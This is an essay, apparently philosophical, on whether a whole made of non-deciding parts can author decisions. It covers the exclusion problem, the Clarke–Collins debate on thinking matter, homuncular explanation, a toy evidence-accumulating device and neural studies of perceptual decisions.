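# Can a System Made of Non-Intelligent Parts Be the Author of Its Own Decisions?

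## What does it mean for a person made of parts to be the author of a decision?

People decide things, yet they consist of cells and molecules that decide nothing. Philosophers of mind and of action ask how both can be true. Perhaps a person built from such parts really is the source of what she does, or perhaps the parts alone produce her actions and "she decided" is only a convenient way of speaking. One old answer is that the decider has no parts. In the seventeenth century René Descartes held that the mind is an immaterial soul, distinct from the body it moves. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to him in 1643 to ask how such a soul could move a body it could not touch. Most philosophers have since given up on souls, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), but they still have to explain how something made entirely of parts that decide nothing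 can be the source of a decision.

A woman decides to have tea, reaches for a cup, and closes her fingers on it. What caused the cup to be in her hand? The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich discusses such a reach in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* and finds three candidates: the person, her intention, and the firing of neurons in her motor cortex.

### Three causes for one movement

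In ordinary speech, people say that the woman took the cup. Roderick Chisholm, a twentieth-century defender of the view that persons are causes in their own right, argued from such talk that if "Jones raised his arm" is ever true, then an agent brought something about. This is not a strong argument, since people also say that the wind shut the door.

Her intention explains why her hand went to the cup and not to the biscuits. It also seems to make the reach something she does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* compares a blink with a wink. The same eyelid closes in both, but only the winker means something by it.

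Physiologists can trace the movement back from the fingers to the contracting muscle fibres, from there to the chemicals that motor neurons release where nerve meets muscle, and so on into the brain. They find no step along the way that only a wish could explain. Some philosophers argue from this that since physicists have never needed a purely mental event to explain a physical one, it is very unlikely that they ever will.

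An action can usually have several causes without any problem. A friend suggests tea, and the suggestion leads to the woman's decision, which in turn leads to her reach. But on the usual picture, her neurons are enough by themselves to cause the movement, and her intention seems to be enough to cause it too, at the same moment.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates the difficulty with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. Twelve-year-old Douglas stands in his grandparents' cupola at dawn, pointing and giving orders, and the courthouse clock booms, the birds leap from the trees and the sun comes up. If this really happened, we would think the boy deluded. The turning cogwheel and the swinging clapper were already enough to make the clock boom, so his orders added nothing. Yablo points out that we are relying on what philosophers call the exclusion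 principle, the general rule that if things distinct from X already guarantee an outcome, then X is irrelevant to it. But physical events in Douglas's body also guarantee that his finger moves, and his decision is apparently distinct from them. By the same principle, then, he deserves no more credit for moving his finger than for raising the sun, and the woman deserves none for picking up her cup.

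Yablo does not accept that conclusion, and few people do. But the rule that leads to it seemed harmless when applied only to clocks.

Himmelreich shows that philosophers have used the rule to argue in both directions. Richard Taylor, writing in the 1960s, was sure that persons act, and he inferred that intentions and other inner events could not be the real causes of what they do. Others start from muscle contractions and nerve impulses and find no role left for the person; David Velleman writes that such causes "crowd me out". Alvin Goldman asked in 1970 how an agent can cause her acts if her wants and beliefs cause them, and he answered by dropping the rule and letting both be causes. Whether the rule applies depends largely on what counts as "distinct". A boy in a cupola is clearly distinct from the cogwheels of a clock across town, but it is much less clear that a woman, or her intention,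 is distinct from her neurons.

### Terms

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a being that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. If someone jogs the woman's elbow and her hand knocks the cup over, her arm has moved but she has not done anything. Most philosophers tie acting to intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson the view that an event is an action if the agent did it intentionally under some description, even if it has other descriptions that never crossed her mind. So if the clink of the cup wakes the baby, waking the baby is something she did, though not on purpose. The author of a decision is whoever we rightly credit as its source. Philosophers disagree about whether that takes more than being an agent.

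An efficient cause, in Aristotle's sense, is the source of a change, such as an adviser whose advice leads to an action or the father of a child. In the cup case, it is whatever sets the arm moving. Aristotle classed a thing's parts as a different kind of cause. In the translation of his *Physics* on the University of Oregon's *Aristotle* page, the parts of a whole are causes in the sense of what the thing comes from, as silver is of a cup. On that scheme, the woman's cells could be causes of her without being the source of her reaching. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid later reserved the term "efficient cause" for beings with will and understanding.

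Composition is the relation between parts and the whole they make up. Formally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition*, some things compose a whole when all of them are parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. The woman's atoms compose her in this sense. Her cells alone do not, because the fluid between them is also part of her. Being composed of atoms does not by itself imply anything about what she can or cannot do.

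Reduction is a stronger claim. To reduce one thing to another is to show that it is nothing over and above the other. The woman's intention reduces to a state of her brain if intending to have tea just is being in that state. Someone can think the neurons are more basic than the intention and still deny this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out about pain.

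Many philosophers who deny reduction accept supervenience, the view that nothing can differ at a higher level unless something differs at a lower one. If the woman had wanted coffee at that moment, something in her brain would have been different. The reverse need not hold, since she might have wanted tea just as much if a few neurons had fired differently. Philosophers call the particular brain state that embodies her intention on this occasion its realizer.

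The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises two cautions. First, some mental facts may depend on more than the brain, since seeing a cup and hallucinating one could involve exactly the same neural activity. Second, supervenience only describes how things vary together and doesn't explain why they do. A circle's area supervenes on its radius and its radius on its area, yet they cannot each determine the other.

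The woman is a substance, in the philosopher's sense of a thing that exists in its own right and lasts through changes. Her coming to want tea is an event, which happens at a time and is then over. One of the main disputes about action is, according to *Agent Causation and Acting for Reasons*, about which sort of thing X stands for in "X caused Y". On the event-causal account, X is an event such as her forming the intention, and her acting consists in such events causing the movement in the right way. Believers in agent causation say that X is the woman herself, and deny that this is shorthand for anything else.

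A level of description is a vocabulary together with the facts one can state in it. "She wants tea" belongs to one level and "these motor neurons fired" to another. Himmelreich reports that some readers dismissed his use of levels as unmotivated, while others found it too obvious to publish.

### Four questions

There are several worries about whether the woman is the author of her reach, and a person can have one without having the others.

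1. Can mindless parts add up to something intelligent? No neuron in the woman's head knows what tea is, so it needs explaining how she does.
2. Do the parts leave the whole anything to cause? Suppose she does know what tea is, and wants some. Her neurons may still be enough to move her arm, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that an effect with one full cause should not be given a second.
3. Is there a self beyond the parts? "She" might name some further thing, or only a body, a brain and a run of connected events. Those who follow Reid think that an author has to be a cause that nobody can break down into events.
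4. Do fixed laws remove choice? If the past and the laws of nature had already settled on tea, it is hard to see how coffee was ever open to her.

Answering yes to the first question does not commit us to answering yes to the second. Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain produces the mind but that the mind has no effects. On their view, the woman is intelligent, but her intelligence has no effect on what she does. Showing that her intention moved her arm does not help much with the third question either, because someone can grant that and still ask what the intention has to do with her.

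The philosopher Christian List makes a similar division in Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), an interview about his book on free will. He groups sceptics by what they fail to find in the physical world: goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities, or causal control over action. He does not include the self, but it belongs here because authorship involves crediting someone, and readers may still want to know who that is after the other three questions are answered.

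### Composition and determinism are separate problems

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses an example to show why this has to be a claim about the whole world. Ted sees that the football is on, feels thirsty and heads for the fridge to get a beer. Seeing the football and feeling thirsty do not strictly guarantee the trip, because the phone might ring with terrible news or an asteroid might be about to hit the house. Only the state of the whole world can rule out every interruption. So a determinist about the woman holds that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails everything that happens this afternoon, including her reaching for her cup.

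This differs from fate, which would bring the cup to her hand whatever she decided, and from predictability, because no finite creature inside the world could calculate the outcome.

Determinism and composition can each hold without the other, because determinism relates the state of the world at one moment to its state at another, while composition relates a person to her atoms at a single moment.

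Suppose first that some events in her motor neurons happen by pure chance. List considers it an open question whether the world works this way, since that depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. She would still consist of atoms, and her neurons would still physically cause her reaching, in the sense that they would fix its probability. Philosophers use the term causal closure for the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and a weakened version of the principle allows for causes that only fix probabilities. So almost the same question remains about what is left for her to cause, and a random event in a nerve cell is not a promising candidate for her decision.

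A thing can also have no parts and still follow fixed laws. A point particle in Newtonian physics has no parts, and the forces on it determine its path. A soul could be like that. Gottfried Leibniz compared mind and body to two clocks that God had wound up in advance to chime together, without the mind ever moving the body. On his view, the mind is immaterial, but its course is still fixed. Leibniz credited God with this arrangement, whereas a determinist would credit laws of nature, but a soul without parts could also obey a law under which each thought determined the next.

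People confuse the two problems partly because both can be pictured as a puppet on strings. In determinism, the strings come from the distant past, while in Yablo's "threat from below" they come from the puppet's own insides at the moment it moves. Quantum chance would not free the woman from her neurons, because it bears only on determinism. Likewise, proving that her intention really moved her arm would not show that she could have had coffee.

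### What hangs on the answer

A guest thanks the woman if she hands him the cup and resents her if she empties it into his lap, unless someone pushed her. P. F. Strawson called gratitude and resentment "reactive attitudes", and they make sense only if people are in some way the source of what they do. If her deliberating and deciding have no influence on what her body does, she is close to being a spectator of it, and thanking her is like thanking Douglas for the sunrise.

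Explaining actions by reasons is also at stake. The woman reached for the cup because she wanted tea, but if her wanting did not cause her reach, it is unclear that it explains anything. Economists who explain a change in the oil price by what traders believe would face the same problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Fodor on mental causation* (2007), writes that if his wanting is not literally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world". A minority of philosophers, among them Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon, hold that reasons explain actions without causing them. On their view, the woman's wanting tea can explain her reach whatever her neurons are doing.

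People could hardly live without treating one another as authors, but this is not evidence that they are authors, as the interviewer in *Nautilus* concedes before List begins his defence.

### The positions

The main positions are easiest to compare by what their holders would make of the cup.

| Question | Position | The cup case |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Materialism | Matter organised as she is can know what tea is. |
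| Intelligence | Substance dualism | Only an immaterial mind can know that. |
| Causation | Interactionism | Her mind moves her body, and her body affects her mind. |
| Causation | Parallelism | Mind and body keep in step without touching. |
| Causation | Epiphenomenalism | Her neurons move her hand, and her intention is a by-product. |
| Causation | Reductive materialism | Her intention is a neural event, so there is only one cause. |
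| Causation | Nonreductive physicalism | Her intention depends on her neurons, differs from them, and still moves her hand. |
| Causation | Emergentism | The organised whole has powers of its own, and physical causes alone are not enough. |
| Self | Reductionism about persons | "She" is a body, a brain and a series of connected events. |
| Self | Event-causal account | She acts when her wanting and intending cause the reach in the right way. |
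| Self | Agent causation | She causes it herself, as a lasting thing. |
| Self | Volitionism | An act of will, itself uncaused, is the source. |
| Self | Dual standpoint theory | Her agency makes sense only from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. |
| Law | Compatibilism | She can choose tea even if the past had settled it. |
| Law | Incompatibilism | If the past had settled it, she had no choice. |

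Most of these views can be combined. A reductive materialist may or may not be a compatibilist, and an agent-causal theorist need not believe in souls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the event-causal account is by far the most widely held view of action today, in part because it requires only causation between events. Critics object that it leaves only a sequence of events in which nobody does anything.

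## Can a whole have a power that none of its parts has?

No neuron knows what tea is, but it doesn't obviously follow that a brain made of neurons cannot know it either. Two Englishmen, Samuel Clarke and Anthony Collins, argued over an early version of this inference in pamphlets published in 1707 and 1708. Clarke was a clergyman who defended Newton's physics, and Collins was a free-thinker who had been a friend of the philosopher John Locke.

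The dispute began with Locke, who wrote in 1690 that we may never know whether some material beings think, because God could as easily give suitably arranged matter the power of thought as attach an immaterial thinker to it. Many clergymen were appalled, and one, Richard Bentley, preached in 1692 that not even God could make matter think. In 1706 the biblical scholar Henry Dodwell published a book arguing that the soul dies with the body unless God intervenes. Clarke replied in a public letter containing a single philosophical argument, which Collins attacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003), the pamphlets got longer each time and Clarke got more irritated.

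### Clarke's argument

Clarke wanted to show that the soul is immaterial, since he thought its immortality followed from that. His reasoning runs like this:

1. Every material thing consists of parts that are distinct from one another.
2. Any real quality of a material whole is the sum of qualities of the same kind in its parts, as the height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar.
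3. So if a brain were conscious, its particles would be conscious too, and each person would be a crowd of tiny thinkers.
4. A person is not a crowd. She has one consciousness, which does not divide into smaller ones.
5. So whatever is conscious in her has no parts, and is not a brain or any other system of matter.

Clarke asked his readers to imagine three particles, or three hundred, lying a mile apart. Nobody would say that they make up one conscious being. He could not see how pushing them together until they touched would make them "any whit less truly distinct beings," or how any arrangement could turn them into a single thinker. On this view, the woman's brain is just the same particles placed closer together.

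Immanuel Kant later called this line of thought the "Achilles" argument. Collins accepted much of it. The philosopher Marleen Rozemond notes in *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (2008) that both men agreed that bodies consist of distinct parts. They disagreed about whether organisation can make many things into one, and whether a whole can have a real quality unlike those of its parts. Rozemond argues in *Can Matter Think?* that Clarke's view of causation led him to deny that it can. He thought an effect cannot contain anything its cause lacked, so if a whole had a quality that its parts lacked, something would have come from nothing.

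Attfield (1977), in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*, points out that Clarke's argument is odd because it relies on an idea one would expect from someone trying to reduce the mind to the brain, that a whole is only the sum of its parts. Clarke accepted this idea for matter and concluded that a mind cannot be material, since it is not a sum of anything.

Clarke still had to account for the qualities that seem to belong only to wholes, so he sorted qualities into three classes. Size and motion are real qualities, which belong to the thing itself. Heat, colour, taste and smell are effects that a thing produces in someone who perceives it, so they belong to the perceiver. Magnetism, electrical attraction and gravity are "merely abstract names" for the effects of something else, such as streams of fine matter or, in the case of gravity, the continual action of God. Clarke classed consciousness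 as a real quality, but it does not add up or divide as size does, so he needed a separate reason for putting it there. He called it an "individual power" and held that only a being without parts can have such a power.

### Collins's rose, clock and eye

Collins first objected that Clarke was arguing from ignorance. In the passage of his 1707 *Reply* that Barham and Keck reprint in *Does Matter Think?*, he says that Clarke listed the powers of matter he knew about and concluded that there were no others, though nobody had shown that the list was complete. Particles might have different powers, he argues, and when they unite, the result might be a power of a new kind. This power would not come from nothing, because the different powers of the parts would together cause it.

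He also gave the example of a rose, which can produce a sweet scent in us though none of its particles can do so by itself. Similarly, a clock can do what none of its pieces can. Every piece of a lump of matter has some size, however finely the lump is cut, but changing even a small part of an eye may leave it unable to help anyone see. Powers like the eye's therefore cannot be spread through the parts in the way size is.

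Collins considered the idea that particles differ from one another as the parts of a clock do, but he preferred to suppose that all matter is alike. In that case, every difference between a rose and an eye comes from how their particles are organised.

Clarke replied that the scent of the rose belongs to his second class, since it exists in the person who smells it. Collins fairly objected that he had meant the structure in the rose that produces the scent. Clarke also said that the eye's power of seeing is a mere name, because the eye lets something through and does not see in the sense in which a soul thinks. He argued that one might as well compare the soul's power of thinking to a sieve's power of letting corn through.

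*Clarke's Rejection of Superadded Gravity in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (Wolf, 2019) helps explain why Clarke was willing to go this far. Clarke thought that only something that can begin a motion has a real power. When a stone falls, its path depends entirely on things outside it, so the stone is not doing anything. In his view, God moves it from moment to moment, and "gravity" is our word for the regular pattern. To act necessarily, Clarke wrote, is "not to act at all, but only to be acted upon". By this standard a clock has no powers, because its weight drives it, and a brain would have none either if its particles only push one another. Reid later held a somewhat similar view of agents.

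Collins saw no reason why God could not have given matter the power to gravitate once and for all, and then left it to act. Clarke's standard also makes his claim about wholes much less interesting. If "power" means the power to start a motion with no prior push, then on Clarke's view no piece of matter has one, whether it is a whole clock or a single part. Collins was asking about powers in the ordinary sense, in which a clock can keep time and a loose cogwheel can't.

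### Which examples hold up

In a later pamphlet Collins offered roundness and the harmony of a musical instrument as examples of properties that a whole can have when none of its parts does. A round body is not made of smaller round bodies, and no part of the instrument makes the harmony alone.

Roundness does not help him much. An arc is not a circle, but Clarke replied that both obey the same formula. Attfield points out that we also need to know how the arcs lie in relation to each other, and that the circle's roundness then follows by geometry. This matters because two semicircles can form a circle or a letter S, with the same lengths and curvatures in both cases. So even where Clarke has the stronger argument, he has to rely on arrangement, which he leaves out when he talks of sums.

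He also handles the instrument fairly well. The harmony is sound in the listener's mind and motion in the strings and the air, and he says that in both places it is the same in kind as what makes it up.

The rose is a better example than Clarke allowed. Something about the petals produces the scent, and it depends on how their matter is put together, though Clarke was right that the scent as someone experiences it is not in the petals. Chemists can now say more precisely that a molecule can smell sweet though its atoms have no smell. William Uzgalis argues that later discoveries in chemistry and biology, from organic molecules to cells and organs, underline how many properties depend on organisation.

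The sieve does not support Clarke's argument as he wanted, though it is true that an eye by itself sees nothing and that the person does the seeing. Wire woven into a mesh sifts corn, but the same wire in a loose heap does not. Even if someone calls sifting a mere name for what happens to the corn, the mesh still differs from the heap in its organisation.

Clocks and horses are the hardest cases for Clarke. Attfield remarks that a clock does not show the time by having parts that show the time, and that a physiologist will not explain how a horse runs by finding a power to run in its nerves or muscles. Clarke could still insist that these powers don't exist, but he would then be close to denying that there are horses, since being alive, and typically being able to run, is part of what makes something a horse.

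The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Clarke-Collins Correspondence*, thought Collins's clock "cannot be improved upon today" as an argument that a system can have properties its parts lack. He wrote that almost all of science and engineering is on Collins's side, because scientists and engineers are always studying and building such systems. They aren't just talking loosely, since an engineer who took Clarke's principle seriously would have to look for a timekeeping part in every clock, and there isn't one.

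The clock's power is not mysterious, because a clockmaker can use the laws of mechanics to work out from a drawing how fast the hands will turn. Attfield argues that there is no contradiction in supposing that something with all the parts and structure of a clock fails to keep time, but this is true only because the laws of nature could have been different. The power is new only in the sense that no part has it, which is all Collins needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such properties "emergent", and cites the philosopher William Wimsatt for the view that they stay emergent even after they have been explained. The emergentists who hold that physical causes are not enough to account for what an organised whole does make a much stronger claim.

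### The fallacy of composition

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of inferring that a whole has a property merely because each of its parts has it. Every brick in a house weighs less than the bricklayer, but the house weighs more. The argument that a brain can't think because none of its particles can relies on the same inference, since being unable to think is also a property.

Inferences from parts to whole sometimes have true conclusions. If every part of a cup is silver, the cup is silver. Whether such an inference is safe depends on the property, so anyone who makes it has to explain why it is safe for the property in question.

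Clarke based his inference on a general principle, that the real qualities of a material whole are always of the same kind as those of its parts. If the principle were true, his inference would be valid, so it is a little unfair to accuse him of the fallacy of composition. His argument fails because clocks, sieves and horses are counterexamples to the principle. A person who says "neurons don't think, so brains don't" without offering a principle has a weaker argument than Clarke did.

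It is also possible to make the opposite mistake. Two claims are easy to run together:

- Wholes can have powers that none of their parts has.
- Thought is one of those powers.

Collins needed both the claim about wholes in general and the claim about thought. The clock is good evidence for the first but hardly any for the second, because a clock has powers its parts lack and still does not think.

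### Is thought one of these powers?

Collins did have some evidence about thought in particular. People gradually forget things that they don't recall now and then, and he thought a brain whose particles are always being replaced would explain this better than an unchanging soul. Human thinking also begins and ends, as we would expect if it were something the body does. This evidence supports the view that the mind depends on the brain, but a believer in souls could reply that the soul merely uses the brain, as a violinist uses a violin, and plays badly when the strings are worn.

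Clarke then raised a more serious difficulty. The wheels of a clock move and so do its hands, so the effect is the same general kind of thing as its cause. Consciousness does not seem to be the same kind of thing as the motion of particles. Collins granted that a whole and its parts share general kinds of power, such as motion and shape, but replied that a whole can have a specific shape, such as roundness, or a specific motion that no part has. Consciousness might then be a specific sort of motion in the brain. Clarke found this incredible, and he quoted against Collins the materialist Thomas Hobbes's claim that motion can produce only more motion.

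Rozemond thinks that Collins lost the argument here, because he had conceded that parts and wholes must be alike in general kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a stand-off. On its reading, Collins agreed with Locke that God could make an exception to the rule, and had already done so, since motions in matter cause experiences of colour and sound that do not resemble those motions. Clarke denied that even God could do this for thought. But he also held that bodies produce heat and colour in the minds of perceivers, so he could not easily insist that effects always resemble their causes. This weakens his proof that matter cannot think, but it doesn't explain how matter could think.

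Attfield suggests that Collins picked the wrong whole. Just as we say that a horse runs, not that its legs do, the living human being may be conscious rather than her brain. This would fit the way we talk about decisions, since we attribute them to people rather than to their brains. But it doesn't resolve the difficulty about motion, because a human being also consists of moving particles.

Leibniz illustrated the difficulty in section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714) by imagining a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. She would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts. Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, says it is not clear how the argument works. Some readers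 think it depends on the unity of the perceiver, which would make it similar to Clarke's argument, while others think it depends on our inability to explain perception mechanically.

As an argument about explanation, Leibniz's mill argument shows less than he wanted. A visitor to a giant clock would not see timekeeping in any of the wheels either. She would have to work out how the wheels drive one another. So not finding a perception in any part of the mill does not show that the mill has none. The two cases still seem different, because once she has traced all the gears in the clock, nothing about its timekeeping is left to explain. It is hard to say what she would have to trace in the mill to explain perception as fully.

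This is a real problem for materialists. But to conclude that no machine perceives, Leibniz also needs to assume that we could explain everything a machine does by the shapes and pushes of its parts. Collins would not have granted that, because he thought people knew too little about matter to set limits on its powers.

Joseph Priestley, the chemist and Unitarian minister, rejected the idea that matter can only push and be pushed. He set out his materialism in *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777). In the preface to the 1782 edition, he recalls that he had always assumed people have souls distinct from their bodies. He had doubts about how two such different substances could be so closely united, and came to suspect that one of them was superfluous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Priestley* explains that he saw matter as neither inert nor impenetrable, because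 it has forces such as attraction within it. He could therefore say that vibrations in the brain are the basis of thought, and that soul and body are one thing.

Priestley also criticized Clarke's alternative. Clarke was reluctant to deny that souls take up space, since he thought that nothing can act where it is not. Collins had already objected that a soul that takes up space should have parts, like anything else that does. If Clarke replied that those parts were inseparable, then God could presumably make a piece of matter with inseparable parts too, and by Clarke's reasoning that matter could think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, Priestley added that a soul that takes up space would have a shape, which he found implausible.

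Priestley improved on Collins in one respect. He believed that matter has forces of its own, so he did not have to accept the argument, made by Clarke and many others, that thought is active and matter is passive. But attraction is no more like a thought than pushing is, and vibration is a kind of motion. If Leibniz's visitor walked into Priestley's brain, she would find pulls as well as pushes, but she still would not find the perceptions.

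On thought, McCarthy said that artificial intelligence research had "not much---but something" to add to the dispute. He noted that Clarke's list of what the soul does includes memory, judgement and reasoning. By 1989 there were robot arms that took in television pictures and ran on programs that stored facts about the world as sentences of logic, and McCarthy offered these as candidates for what Clarke might have meant by memory and judgement. Nobody had yet traced the whole path from the eye to the hand in a brain, so a determined believer could still put an immaterial soul somewhere along it, but no researcher was looking for one. McCarthy said that an explanation of vision now had to describe how the mechanism is built from simpler parts. Philosophers and scientists have tried to explain intelligence in stages in the same way.

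McCarthy saw a version of Clarke's claim about unity in the work of philosophers such as John Searle, who perhaps regarded having a mind as all or nothing. They would treat a machine with only some mental qualities as a fake. McCarthy preferred to attribute the qualities separately, and was even willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Refusing to say this, he thought, would be like leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system because nobody needs numbers to talk about a set with one member or none. Someone who accepts all this can still side with Clarke about consciousness. Clarke thought that memory and judgement were strong evidence for an immaterial soul, but he rested his proof on "bare Sense or Consciousness itself", and we cannot conclude that anything in a robot arm is conscious because the arm stores facts and picks up blocks.

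## How could a decision-maker be built from parts that decide nothing?

Suppose someone explains the woman's reach by saying that a part of her brain looks over what her eyes send in, weighs tea against coffee and picks the tea. This part now does everything she was supposed to do. If her choosing needed an explanation, so does the part's, and putting a smaller chooser inside it only postpones the problem. Philosophers call the imagined chooser a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, writes that the little man would need something like eyes to watch the neurons firing and a brain to remember what he saw, and that brain would need its own little man, and so on without end.

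### Giving the little man less to do

The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in 1961, arguing that the regress starts only if we make the little man "do everything". The eyes and the nerves behind them do some of the seeing before anything reaches him, so he has less to do than the person he lives in. A second little man inside him could have even less to do, and since the work shrinks at every step, the series can end.

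In 1968 Fodor imagined a little man who ties our shoes by following written instructions. In a passage that Pasanek (2011) reproduces in an online collection of metaphors for the mind, Fodor says that the instructions explain how we tie our shoes. The little man is only a "representative pro tem" for abilities that psychologists cannot yet account for, such as applying an instruction to a pair of laces.

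The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known answer in 1978, and he quotes it in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among subsystems, or homunculi, that evaluate, remember and oversee. The programmer then divides each homunculus into several less clever ones, until those at the bottom can only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. These "can be replaced by a machine", which leaves no intelligence to explain.

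William Lycan applied the method to face recognition, and *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) retells his example. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in profile or straight on. An analyser encodes its features, a librarian compares the code with stored ones, and a "public relations officer" sends the matching name to the speech muscles. The analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that reports each square as 0 or 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains chemicals that react to light.

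Johnson objects that Lycan mixes two kinds of step, dividing a thing into parts and identifying what performs a function. We can take a cell apart to get molecules, but we can't take a gene apart to get its stretch of DNA, because the gene is that stretch, described by what it does. Similarly, we can split recognising a face into smaller tasks and a brain into cells, but someone still has to find out which cells carry out which task. Lycan invented his librarian, and anatomists have not found an organ that does its job, as they found that the heart pumps blood. A diagram of simpler tasks is therefore only a proposal about the brain until someone has matched the tasks to cells.

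Nizami thinks the whole strategy fails. He argues that if controllers sit one inside another, each must have the same responsibilities as the rest, and that neurons don't sit inside other neurons anyway. This may count against Attneave's picture of nested little men, but Lycan's homunculi work side by side as a team. Nizami also holds that states that are about something can't be built from states that are about nothing. This is close to Clarke's principle and needs an argument just as much.

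### Finding the tea in the dark

The method is easiest to judge on a choice simple enough to trace through every part. Suppose there are two tins on a shelf in a dark kitchen, a pale one of tea and a dark one of coffee. A device has to reach for the tea, which may be on the left or the right. It has six kinds of part.

1. There are 101 detectors. Each sends a pulse if it registers more light from the left of the shelf than from the right. In this light each is right 60% of the time. A detector does not decide where the tea is, and it would send the same pulse if the tins held paint.
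2. A counter adds up the pulses. It would add up raindrops in the same way.
3. A comparator sends one signal if the count is 51 or more and another if it is 50 or less. It compares a number with a fixed number, whatever the number stands for.
4. A running total goes up by one for each "left" signal and down by one for each "right" signal. The detectors take fresh readings several times a second, so the total keeps changing. It stores a number and does nothing with it.
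5. A switch closes one circuit when the total reaches plus two, and another when it reaches minus two. It doesn't weigh anything.
6. A motor swings the arm to the left or to the right, depending on which circuit is live.

One detector that is right 60% of the time is not much better than a coin. But if 101 such detectors make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them are right in each round, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens roughly once in fifty rounds. With eleven detectors, the majority would be right only 75% of the time. If the same shadow fooled all 101 detectors at once, the majority would be right no more often than a single detector.

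The running total is more accurate still. It reaches one of the marks if the first two rounds agree and returns to zero if they disagree. The chance of two wrong rounds is 0.02 × 0.02, against 0.98 × 0.98 for two right ones, so the arm goes to the coffee about once in 2,400 attempts. In worse light, when each detector is right only 53% of the time, the majority is right in about 73% of rounds. The arm then finds the tea 88% of the time, after an average of about three rounds. Moving the marks out to plus and minus four raises this to 98%, but the device then takes about eight rounds.

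The switch doesn't decide, even though the arm's movement follows directly from it. It would still close at plus two if someone wired the running total to a turnstile. Only the whole device usually gets the arm to the tea, whichever side the tea is on. In a minimal sense the device has decided, since it has selected one of two options based on evidence.

### Evidence accumulation in monkeys

Neuroscientists have found something like this arrangement in monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and answer with an eye movement. They describe the process with the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. According to the 2012 review *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, the model treats the evidence like a particle that drifts towards one of two boundaries while being jolted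 at random. Stronger evidence makes it drift faster. When the evidence is weak, the particle may hit the wrong boundary, and its arrival time varies a good deal.

Averaging over many decisions smooths out the jolts, so for a long time researchers could only infer them. Steinemann, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, followed single decisions by recording from hundreds of neurons at once in the lateral intraparietal area, towards the back of the brain. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity drifted and jittered as the model predicts. One small group of neurons represented the accumulated evidence, roughly as the running total does in the model. Another group, sensitive to the direction of the dots, appeared to supply the evidence from moment to moment, roughly as the detectors do.

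Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the neurons to a flock of migrating birds. Someone who watches one bird turn many times may still not learn how the flock turns. The threshold stage is harder to locate. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) describes the hypothesis that areas further along the path to the eye muscles apply a threshold to the parietal signal. One obvious candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the parietal neurons and helps an animal turn towards things.

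These experiments show that at least some simple decisions in a living brain have the structure that Attneave and Dennett described. But judging dots, as the monkey does, is much simpler than choosing a drink, as the woman does, and nobody has traced a choice like hers through the brain in this way.

### Parts that make up a decision without causing it

A compositional explanation accounts for what a whole does by what its parts are, what they do and how they are organised. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, the philosophers of science Carl Craver and William Bechtel (2007) argue that the parts' activities constitute the whole's activity and do not cause it. It is natural to say that the closing switch causes the device to choose, as if small parts pushed the whole around, but on their account this mistakes a part for a cause.

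Their main reason is that a cause and its effect have to be distinct. David Lewis's example is that saying a whole sentence does not cause you to say its first half. Craver and Bechtel borrow another example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, about a cookbook's explanation of microwave ovens. The cookbook correctly explains that microwaves speed up the molecules in food, but adds that the molecules then rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat just is the molecules' motion. Similarly, they say, an assassin who charges for stopping all of a general's bodily functions, and then charges extra for her death, "is pulling a fast one".

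The device's parts still cause changes in one another. The detectors' pulses change the counter, and the counter changes the comparator. But the whole sequence is the device's choosing, so it does not cause a separate act of choosing.

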